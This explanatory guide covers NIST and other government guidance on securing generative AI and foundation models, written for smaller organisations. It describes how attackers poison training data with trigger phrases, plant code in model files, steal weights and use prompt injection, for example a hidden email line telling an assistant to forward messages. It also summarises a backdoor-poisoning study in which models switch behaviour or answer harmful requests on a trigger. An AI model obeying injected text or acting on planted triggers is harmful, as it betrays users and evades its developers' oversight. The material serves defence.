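# Government guidance for securing generative AI and dual-use foundation models, and how smaller organisations can use it

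## What official AI security guidance is and who it is for

Governments and their technical agencies publish official AI security guidance to help organisations build artificial intelligence that is hard to attack and hard to misuse. The guidance deals mainly with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code, and with foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In the United States, most of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that cannot require anyone outside the federal government to follow its technical guidance. The British government has a code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European Commission has one for general-purpose models. Most of this material is voluntary, and most of it went through public consultation before it became final.

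### What a generative model consists of, and how people attack it

A generative model starts with training data, usually a very large collection of text, images or code. Software runs through that data many times and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. People use the finished model through an interface, such as a chat window or a connection that other programs use. An attacker can attack the system through its data, software, weights or interface.

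In data poisoning, an attacker changes what a model learns by slipping examples into its training data. The attacker might post web pages that a developer's software will later collect, written so that the resulting model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, then produces faulty code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include that phrase. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) warn in NIST's guide to secure AI development, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that developers may get their datasets from unknown and untrusted sources.

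A developer who does not train a model from scratch downloads one as a file and builds on it. An attacker may have altered the weights in that file or hidden a program in it. Files in some formats, including the "pickle" format common in the Python programming language, can run code when opened. Booth and colleagues add that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, so hidden code could run without anyone noticing.

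The weights can also be stolen. Anyone who copies them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, without having paid for the training, and can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of data) to remove its safeguards. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, counts several versions of the weights, including those from the main training run, those saved at intermediate checkpoints, and those of fine-tuned models. Theft is not a threat to open-weight models, which anyone may download, but tampering is, because users need to know that their copy is the one the developer released.

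The best-known attack at the interface is prompt injection, which hides instructions in the input. Suppose a company's assistant summarises incoming email, and an attacker sends a message that tells the assistant, in white type, to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. The model receives the company's instructions and the attacker's line as one stream of words, and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Booth and colleagues attribute the problem to the blurred boundary between code and data in AI systems, and to the use of plain language to operate them. They also list prompts that tie up a system until it stops serving other users, leaks of confidential information, and simple mistakes in setting up data pipelines. NIST maintains a fuller taxonomy of attacks, with a new draft in 2026.

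### Securing a model and preventing its misuse

In every attack above, somebody interferes with a model or its data against the developer's wishes, but misuse need not involve any interference. A criminal can ask a chatbot for convincing fraud letters and use them to harm outsiders, while the model may be working exactly as its developer built it.

Encryption and access controls protect weights from a thief, but they don't stop a fraudster, who may be a paying customer. A developer can guard against the fraudster by testing before release which harmful tasks the model is good at, training it to refuse them, and watching for suspicious use afterwards. The two problems overlap, most obviously when a thief takes the weights to misuse the model, or when a user words a prompt to get round the safeguards.

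NIST covers cybersecurity and misuse in separate documents. Booth and colleagues confine their guide to cybersecurity and refer readers elsewhere for risks such as privacy, intellectual property and bias. A NIST draft, AI 800-1, covers misuse. A developer who follows the whole cybersecurity guide could protect a model well and still find that it helps customers write malware.

### Dual-use foundation models and the size threshold

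The term "dual-use foundation model" has its official US definition in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the data supplies its own correct answers (the model guesses the next word of a text, for instance, and the text shows whether it guessed right).
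- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might allow the evasion of human control through deception, which, unlike the other two, need not involve a human wrongdoer. A model that could do these things counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from doing them.

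The size condition is vague, since "tens of billions" is not an exact number, but many models fall below it on any reading. Mistral 7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has about seven billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 15 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card, which makes models of this size attractive to developers without much money. A company that fine-tunes Mistral 7B to draft letters has generative AI but not a dual-use foundation model. The order defined generative AI separately, as models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content, and set no minimum size.

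The guidance therefore still applies to the small company. The order told NIST to write secure development practices "for generative AI and for dual-use foundation models", and the second "for" makes it fairly clear that these were two categories, either of which was enough. Only guidance aimed solely at dual-use models stops applying below the threshold. A firm that fine-tunes a seventy-billion-parameter model, such as the larger versions of Meta's open-weight Llama, meets the size criterion and needs to consider the dangerous tasks.

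The NTIA used these terms more loosely in its report on open-weight models, treating "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms. It acknowledged that the AI community often uses "foundation model" with no size requirement, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

Parameter count is also a rough stand-in for danger, since a small model that was good at designing pathogens would have escaped the definition. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on measured ability instead. The German technology news site heise online reports in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* that government agencies are to develop a secret benchmark that the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as "frontier". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the resulting oversight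 as voluntary, with no licensing or approval before release. Developers cannot test their own models against a secret benchmark, but those who join the scheme may ask whether a model in development is likely to qualify.

### NIST's three audiences

Booth and colleagues write for AI model producers, who develop their own generative or dual-use models; AI system producers, who build software on top of such a model; and AI system acquirers, who buy a product or service that uses AI.

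One company can hold several of these roles. A start-up that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model is a system producer. If it also buys an AI service to answer customers' questions, it is an acquirer too. Booth and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of model development, so a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model has taken on at least some of a model producer's work, even though another company did most of the training.

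Organisations that work on the same product share responsibility for it. For example, one might produce the model and another host it inside a system that others use. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer reach an agreement on who does what. They also say that readers need not be experts in security or AI to use the guide, but that putting its recommendations into practice may require such expertise. This caveat matters a great deal for a company with no security staff.

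### Guidelines, standards, codes and laws

Official documents on AI security differ a good deal in how far they bind anyone, and their titles are not a reliable guide.

NIST's guides are voluntary recommendations for everyone outside the federal government. A company may adopt all, part or none of a guide, and no regulator will fine it for the choice. Federal agencies are in a different position, because Congress has made NIST responsible for minimum security requirements for their information systems.

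A technical standard is more exact than guidance. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization usually word requirements so that an assessor can check whether a product or company meets them. Following a standard is also normally voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it.

Not every code of practice is tied to legal duties. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the EU code describes one way to fulfil them. A company can decline to sign the code, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the duties. The British code of practice on AI cyber security is voluntary and is not tied to comparable duties.

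A legal duty comes from a statute or regulation, and an authority can enforce it whether or not the company ever agreed to anything.

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Booth and colleagues describe an agreement between a buyer and the producer of a system or model that sets out which party is responsible for each practice and how each will attest that it has kept to the agreement. Every recommendation in their guide has its own code, so a buyer's lawyer can cite it briefly. Once the producer signs, ignoring a cited recommendation is a breach of contract, even though NIST cannot compel anyone to follow it.

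Procurement does the same on a larger scale, because a government or a big company can put identical terms to all its suppliers. The federal government had already drawn on the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), the general NIST framework that Booth and colleagues adapted to AI, in its supply-chain security work under Executive Order 14028, an earlier order on cybersecurity. A small developer is more likely to encounter NIST's recommendations in a customer's questionnaire than in a letter from a regulator, and it will often have little room to negotiate.

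### How a consultation runs

Before drafting a document, an agency may publish a request for information, a list of open questions that anyone can answer. It may then hold a workshop where developers, researchers and security specialists discuss what the document should contain. The agency next publishes a draft for public comment, with a deadline. Staff read the comments, revise the text and publish either another draft or the final version.

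NIST held a workshop in January 2024 for the guide by Booth and colleagues, took public comments and approved the final text on 25 July, just under nine months after the order that commissioned it. Other projects reorder these steps or add to them. For example, NIST is now writing control overlays for AI, which are sets of security controls chosen from its general catalogue and adjusted for one kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency published a concept paper in August 2025 and opened a Slack channel for discussion. On 8 January 2026, six days before a workshop on a related document, it released an annotated outline of one overlay and asked for initial comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the first public draft.

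Organisations can take part simply by sending an email, but following a Slack channel for a year is harder for a company of five. Commenters should leave out trade secrets, because NIST warns that it may have to release comments under the Freedom of Information Act. Drafts are sometimes used before they are final. For example, NIST is drawing on AI 800-1, its draft guide to misuse, for the overlays.

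### A revoked order and a new name for AI

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with many other orders, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not withdraw the guidance that NIST had written under the order. Trump told the heads of two White House councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate", so withdrawing a document would have taken a separate decision. The guide by Booth and colleagues also has a legal basis in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which the revocation did not change. In October 2026 NIST still listed the guide among the sources for its new overlays. Readers who want the guide's exact definition of "dual-use foundation model" have to look it up in the revoked order.

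On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", including in letters, websites and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and publications keep their wording, and that the new term covers the same technology as the old legal definition of AI. "SI" in a federal document can therefore refer to an ordinary spam filter, and does not have the older meaning of "superintelligence", a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. The definition could change, because the order also started work on a new one to put before Congress. Wiley Rein expects complications if federal terms diverge from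 those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes.

NIST renamed its overlays project on 20 October and said it had not changed earlier publications. The project's page still offers the January outline under its old title, which includes "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) also found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Anyone looking for current American guidance has to search for both terms.

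## The US secure development profile for AI models (NIST SP 800-218A)

SP 800-218A is a guide to secure AI development by Booth and colleagues. NIST calls it a "community profile", meaning a version of its general framework for secure software, the SSDF, adapted to one use. The SSDF sets out tasks such as storing code where only authorised people and tools can reach it. The profile keeps the framework's structure and adds material on things that ordinary software doesn't have, mainly weights and training data. Almost all of this material is in one twelve-page table.

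### Twenty practices and 48 tasks

Each practice in the table is a general aim, such as protecting code and data from tampering. Each has one or more tasks that an organisation carries out to achieve it. The practices fall into four groups, some with more AI-specific material than others.

| Group | Practices | Tasks | High priority | Medium | Low | New for AI | No AI-specific addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
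| Prepare the organisation (PO) | 5 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Protect software (PS) | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Produce well-secured software (PW) | 9 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Respond to vulnerabilities (RV) | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 48 | 21 | 22 | 5 | 6 | 10 |

A high-priority task is critically important for the security of model development compared with other tasks. A medium-priority task directly supports that security, and a low-priority task helps but is generally no more important than most other tasks. The general framework does not rank its tasks. Booth and colleagues offer their ranking as a starting point from which organisations set their own priorities. A company short of time will have to do so, because 21 of the 48 tasks are rated high.

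Only six of the profile's tasks are new. They cover monitoring development environments (PO.5.3), protecting training data (PS.1.2) and weights (PS.1.3), and three kinds of work on training data (PW.3.1 to PW.3.3). The other tasks come from the SSDF, usually with advice on applying them to a model. Ten have no such advice, and their rows are marked "No additions to SSDF 1.1".

One of those ten, task PW.2.1, did change. It calls for a review of the software's design. In the general framework, the review is done by a qualified person who did not work on the design "and/or" by automated tools. The profile drops the "or", so the task now calls for both. This is much harder for a team in which everybody worked on the design.

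### How to read a row

The row for PS.1.3, on protecting weights, is typical of the new material. In paraphrase, it contains the following.

| Part of the row | Content |
|---|---|
| Practice | PS.1: protect code and data of all kinds from tampering and unauthorised access |
| Task | PS.1.3: protect the weights and configuration settings (not part of SSDF 1.1) |
| Priority | High |
| R1 | Keep weights apart from the data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning |
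| R2 | Monitor weights continuously for changes and, if the model is closed, for leaks |
| R3 | During development, give people and programs only the access they need |
| R4 | Add further protection in proportion to the risk |
| Reference | Entry 10 in a list of common weaknesses of language-model applications from OWASP, a software security non-profit |

"R" stands for a recommendation, something the organisation should do, so PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation in this row. Other rows also have items marked "C", for things the organisation should consider doing, and "N", for informational notes. The whole table has 59 recommendations, 16 considerations and 11 notes.

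The difference between R and C can be large. PS.1.1, the neighbouring task on storing code, recommends allowing only indirect access to weights, so a program can send the model a question and receive the answer but cannot read the weights file. It also lists preventing all human access to the weights as a consideration. A company can reasonably follow the recommendation but decide, after weighing the consideration, not to adopt it.

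R4 in the PS.1.3 row gives examples of further protection, which differ greatly in the resources they require. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, and a developer can compute one with a single command. Encryption and digital signatures take more work because somebody has to manage the keys. Multi-party authorisation prevents any one person from opening or moving the weights alone, so it requires enough staff to share the job. An air-gapped environment has no connection to outside networks. SP 800-218A leaves the choice to the organisation and doesn't specify which level of risk calls for which measure.

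### Preparing the organisation and its computers

Much of the PO group is about management. A developer should include AI in its security requirements, pass those requirements on to suppliers, decide who is responsible for what, and train staff in how attackers target models. It should also automate security work, ideally with tools doing the vast majority of it (note under PO.3.1). If a check shows risk above a set level, the developer should consider having a person review and approve the result (PO.4.1).

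PO.5 is more technical. It deals with environments, meaning the separate sets of computers and accounts on which a company trains, builds and tests. Task PO.5.1, with seven items, has more AI-specific advice than any other in the table. A developer should:

- limit how much computing each user of the model can consume during development;
- keep sensitive data only in approved places;
- give each part of the training pipeline, and the registry where finished models are stored, the least access it needs;
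- watch continuously for changes to models in that registry;
- configure every environment securely;
- look for "plaintext secrets", such as a password that somebody has pasted into a script.

The seventh item, a consideration, is to isolate the environments from one another as far as feasible. This limits the damage from a break-in. For example, someone who gets into a researcher's test notebook should not be able to reach the training run from there.

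PO.5.3 adds continuous monitoring of everything that hosts a model or related resources, with alerts when activity passes a risk threshold. For example, an alert might be triggered when an account that normally reads a few files a day starts copying out hundreds of gigabytes one night. SP 800-218A doesn't discuss how a company without night staff would make sure someone receives the alert.

### Protecting weights, data and releases

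SP 800-218A widens the SSDF's practice PS.1 from code to "code and data", and extends secure storage under PS.1.1 to models, weights, pipelines and reward models. A reward model is a second model that scores the main model's answers during training, and so determines which behaviour the training reinforces. Developers should store it separately from the main model and the data, presumably because someone who could quietly change the scores could also change what the main model learns.

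Under PS.1.2, a developer should continuously monitor data for tampering and, if the data isn't public, for leaks. The developer should also consider keeping the data after training, because old training data can help explain a flaw found later in the model (RV.3.1).

The remaining PS tasks concern releases. Developers should publish hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components, so customers can check that their files are genuine (PS.2.1). They should archive records of each release, including why they chose the model and how they trained it (PS.3.1). They should also track provenance, the record of where the model and its parts came from (PS.3.2). Under the same task, a company that trains a model on payment or health records should decide whether to restrict the model to people already allowed to see those records, since a model can repeat parts of its training data to anyone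 who uses it.

### Checking training data for poison

PW.3, which covers data integrity, is the only entirely new practice in the table. PW.3.1 is to analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it, and to mitigate the risks. Suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering, data cleaning and fact-checking, and developers should consider having a person review the data. PW.3.2 is to track where all the data came from and document which data have no known origin. PW.3.3 is to add adversarial samples (examples of attacks) to the training and testing data so that the model gets better at withstanding attacks.

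PW.3.1 has high priority, but it is unclear whether anyone can do it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of a very large collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

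The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight set-ups. They tested each set-up with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, and ran each combination three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

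Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size. The attack did not work with 100. Training the largest model on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest made no difference to whether the attack worked.

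The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If all the training documents had averaged 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, there would have been about 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Checking the data by hand, as PW.3.1 suggests, is therefore close to useless against this attack on a large web collection, and so is any rule that accepts a dataset because only a tiny fraction of it looks suspicious.

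Automated filters are more likely to work, at least against crude poison. A program that looks for random tokens would probably catch these documents. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during training, but a real attacker would want something more useful and less conspicuous. In smaller experiments, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, again mattered most. These examples are fluent text, which is harder to filter, although a filter for harmful content might catch the ones used to fine-tune Llama.

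None of the models trained from scratch had more than 13 billion parameters, so it remains uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for the far larger models that leading companies train. But the trend gives no reason to expect that size protects a model. The result suggests that PW.3.2 is more valuable to developers than its medium priority implies. A company that knows where its data came from can leave out sources that strangers can edit, without having to identify the poisoned documents. This is easiest in fine-tuning, where a dataset may be small enough for the company to know every contributor and read every line.

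### Acquired models and the search for backdoors

Many developers never see the original training data, because they start from someone else's model. PW.4.1 suggests considering an existing model instead of creating a new one. Under PW.4.4, a developer should verify an acquired model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and do the same for any datasets, reward models, configuration settings and adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) that come with it. The developer should also scan and thoroughly test the model and these components for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

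PW.7.2 applies to models built in-house as well, and is more specific. It calls for scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors "and other security issues". PW.8 adds tests of the running model, including red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws. Developers should retest a model whenever they retrain it or add new data sources.

"Scan" covers two very different jobs here. The first is looking for hidden programs in a model file, which resembles ordinary antivirus work. A developer can avoid much of the problem by using a file format that cannot run code. The profile lists this as a consideration under PW.6.1, a low-priority task mainly about the tools that turn source code into working programs. It deserves a higher priority for anyone who downloads models, because it takes very little effort.

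The other job is to find a backdoor that the model has learned. This kind of backdoor is in the model's weights rather than in a hidden program, and a poisoned weight looks like any other number. Instead of inspecting the weights, a tester can try to provoke the bad behaviour, but this requires the trigger, and a close guess may not be enough. When Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked similar to the real trigger, the fine-tuned Llama models mostly kept refusing harmful requests.

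Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When the researchers continued training the language-switching models on clean data only, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to explain the differences and call for more research on defences.

Security specialists have faced a similar problem for decades. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) cites computer scientist Fred Cohen's result that no algorithm can detect malware in every case. Antivirus programs are still useful, and the paper notes that theoretical limits have never stopped practical progress. Some analysis tools raise false alarms and others miss real flaws, so users need to know which error their tool makes.

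The model scan recommended in PW.7.2 is worth running because it can find known malware and some crude backdoors. A clean result is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, so it does not justify promising a customer a "backdoor-free" model. Comparing a download's hash with the one published by a trusted developer is a narrower check, but it is easier and shows definitively whether the file has changed since the hash was published.

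### Inputs, outputs and NIST's proof about guardrails

Under task PW.5.1, developers should log, analyse and validate all of a model's inputs and outputs, and clean up or drop those with problems. They should also encode inputs and outputs so that they cannot run as code. For example, if a model's answer contains web script, the customer's browser should display it as text instead of running it.

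Encoding is well understood, but deciding which prompts are malicious is much harder. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a mathematical argument that no fixed set of rules can do it perfectly. Apostol Vassilev is a NIST scientist who co-wrote the profile. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June as support for abandoning a "one and done" model of security.

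The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in a later form due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Call the operator's policy Π and the set of prompts that it forbids Γ. A checker is a procedure that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof establishes it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Γ is infinite. Whatever the longest forbidden prompt is, anyone can make a longer one by putting a harmless request in front of it, followed by "Ignore this".
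2. Pick a number *n*, and take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". There are only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. So the statement is true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.
3. Suppose that the checker could verify this statement for some *x*. Then one could write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that *x*. The only part of the program that depends on *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes up about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is therefore much shorter than *n*.
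4. But then a program shorter than *n* has output *x*, which contradicts the statement. So the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev concludes from this that no policy will stop every adversarial prompt. NIST's wording is that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

That conclusion goes further than the four steps justify. They establish that no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. But the statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. A filter that refused every prompt would be finite and impossible to get past, but useless. The claim therefore has to be about guardrails that still let legitimate users through, and the proof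 never uses that condition.

Vassilev also gives other reasons why the practical claim is plausible. Human language is ambiguous, and there are endless ways to reword a request. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Attackers hide requests in poems, role-play and pictures made of keyboard characters. In tests from 2025, prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

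Vassilev also assumes that the attack comes through text prompts, that the system contains something the operator wants to keep from users, and that the policy is a finite set of rules. The main theorem covers an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. A second version covers real models, which have a finite context window (the amount of text they can take in at once). The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev replies that testing every prompt that fits in the window would take more resources than there are on Earth, and assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible attacks.

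A certificate of resistance to malicious prompts therefore covers only the attacks that the testers tried. If a laboratory certifies a chatbot in March, the certificate doesn't cover a new kind of prompt invented in April. NIST passes on three suggestions from Vassilev: red teams that constantly look for new attacks, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation for quick recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. Updates help because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones, and the proof doesn't show how to find a prompt that beats the new rules.

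The argument does not apply to every check in the profile. Checking a file against its published hash, for example, gives a definite answer that stays valid until the file changes. But the argument does apply to how the profile ranks its tests. The profile gives high priority to retesting a model after retraining or adding data (PW.8.2), but medium priority to scanning and testing models "frequently" for undetected flaws (RV.1.2). A new attack can work on a model that has not changed for a year, so an operator who retests only after changes will miss it. For a chatbot open to the public, frequent testing should rank at least as high as retesting after changes.

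### Rolling back or withdrawing a model

The RV group covers flaws found later. Developers should log and analyse all model inputs and outputs, monitor vulnerability and incident databases, and tell the organisations that use the model how to report problems (RV.1.1). They should also include models in their policy on disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities (RV.1.3).

RV.2.2 covers how to respond to a flaw. A programmer can often fix a bug in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. A flaw in a model's weights may require new training, and Booth and colleagues recommend that plans account for the time and expense of rebuilding the model. Developers should decide beforehand on criteria for when to stop using a model and when to roll back to an earlier version. They should also consider being ready to switch the model off at any time and carry on by other means. A company that answers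 customers' questions with a chatbot could need only a shared mailbox and a rota of people to read it.

A company can roll back a model only if it has kept the earlier version. RV.2.2, which covers rollback, has high priority but partly depends on PS.3.1, the task of archiving each release, which has low priority. A company that works through the high-priority tasks first could write a rollback plan and then find during an incident that it has no earlier version to restore.

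### What the profile leaves out

The profile covers the development of AI models, which includes finding data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems, most of data governance, and every risk other than cybersecurity. The line between development and operation is blurred, because the profile includes logging a model's inputs and withdrawing it after an incident, which companies do once the model is in use. Still, a firm that only runs a finished AI product will find little about its daily work, and the profile largely omits the recovery from attacks that Vassilev recommends.

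NIST SP 800-218A does not treat AI-written code differently from other code. It assumes that developers will check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

SP 800-218A says organisations should choose among the tasks in its table according to risk, cost, feasibility and applicability, and may adapt or omit items, rather than treat the table as a checklist. If they cannot apply secure practices to some part of a model, as often happens with the origins of trained weights, they should document the gap. This flexibility suits companies of very different sizes, but it means a customer learns very little from a company's claim to follow SP 800-218A and needs to ask which tasks the company has done and how.

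The profile mostly doesn't explain how to carry out its tasks. For example, PW.3.1 names anomaly detection as a method but gives no tool, threshold or sample size. The profile says NIST is considering adding a column of implementation examples in a future version, each a single sentence suggesting a way to do part of a task, and it invites readers to send in ideas.

Until then, the examples are in the general SSDF, and the profile "should not be used without" it. For example, PW.1.2, on tracking security requirements and design decisions, is one of ten tasks with no AI-specific addition. Its row in the profile has little more than the task's name, while the SSDF describes what to record and when to review it. A newcomer therefore has to read the two documents side by side.

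### Version 1.2 of the underlying framework

The profile builds on SSDF version 1.1, which NIST published in February 2022. NIST has since drafted a successor, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), in response to Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, which called for an update on the secure and reliable development and delivery of software. NIST released the draft on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026.

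The draft adds two practices. One of them, PO.6, is a plan for continuous improvement with three tasks: updating development environments as threats change, finding new ways to avoid errors, and improving the response to vulnerabilities. The third task includes reviewing old decisions, such as a decision not to issue a fix.

PS.4 is about preventing software updates from breaking things for customers. Its four tasks are to test every release thoroughly, send updates out in stages, starting with a few systems, provide a way to roll back, and keep the delivery system reliable. Preferably, customers should control when they update. Both practices are for software in general, but they would suit AI well. When a start-up builds on another company's model, its product's behaviour can change overnight if the supplier replaces that model. PS.4 would give the start-up a standard term to ask for in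 the contract.

NIST had planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but it does not appear to be final. The project's web page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still gave 1.1 as the final version when NIST updated it on 13 April. NIST lists only version 1.1 and the AI profile as final publications in the series.

NIST has not updated the AI profile to match the draft of SSDF version 1.2, and the draft does not include the profile's additions. In the draft, PS.1 again covers only code, the monitoring task PO.5.3 is absent, and SP 800-218A is not listed in the references. The two documents also use the number PW.3 differently. It was originally an SSDF practice on third-party software, which NIST retired in 2021 when it moved the contents elsewhere. The AI profile reuses the number for checks on training data. As a result, PW.3.1 in the draft refers readers to the task of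 telling suppliers about security requirements, while PW.3.1 in the profile is the analysis of data for poisoning. A contract that cites "PW.3.1" should therefore name the document and the version.

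## The US risk profile for generative AI (NIST AI 600-1)

NIST approved AI 600-1, usually known as the Generative AI Profile, on 25 July 2024, the same day as the secure development profile. AI 600-1 is much broader, covering false answers, copyright and energy use as well as security, and it adapts a different document, the AI Risk Management Framework.

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* in January 2023, at the direction of Congress, as a voluntary guide for organisations of any size that design, build, deploy or use AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, and applies at every stage. The other three usually apply to a particular AI system. "Map" means working out how people will use it and what could go wrong, "measure" means testing and assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding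 what to do about them and doing it. Each function has categories and subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome, such as having evaluated and documented a system's security.

The titles are easy to confuse. The profile is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which has "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile" in its subtitle.

### The twelve risks

NIST chose risks that generative AI creates or worsens and for which there was already evidence in mid-2024. It left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The last column of the table shows how many suggested actions NIST tagged with each risk. Many actions have several tags, so the column adds up to far more than the 212 actions in the profile.

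| Risk | What it covers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 31 |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | 18 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime | 31 |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it | 29 |
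| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | 4 |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse results for some groups or languages, and output that is too uniform | 57 |
| Human-AI configuration | People who trust a system too much or too little, or become emotionally attached to it | 58 |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale, whether or not anyone intends it | 73 |
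| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself | 51 |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent | 14 |
| Value chain and component integration | Problems that come with other companies' data, models or software | 36 |

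A short list of actions does not mean that NIST considers a risk minor, because the public working group that informed the profile looked at only four subjects: governance, pre-release testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where content came from and how it has changed). Content provenance accounts for much of the long list under information integrity. Confabulation has a quarter as many actions, though ordinary chatbot users probably encounter it more often.

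Some of the profile's evidence is also dated. In 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine did. Models have become far more capable since then, so developers should not rely on that finding.

### How to read an action number

Every action has a number such as MS-2.7-008, where "MS" stands for the measure function, "2.7" for the subcategory and "008" for the eighth action under it. The outcome for Measure 2.7 is that an organisation has evaluated and documented its system's security and resilience, and MS-2.7-008 is one suggested step towards it. The profile has 58 actions under govern (GV), 39 under map (MP), 72 under measure (MS) and 43 under manage (MG).

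Each group of actions ends with a line of "AI actor tasks", such as AI development or procurement, which roughly indicates who should read it. The numbering has gaps, such as the jump from Govern 2.1 to Govern 3.2, because NIST wrote actions for only 49 of the framework's subcategories. NIST suggests that organisations also use the general framework and its playbook, a companion guide.

### Information security

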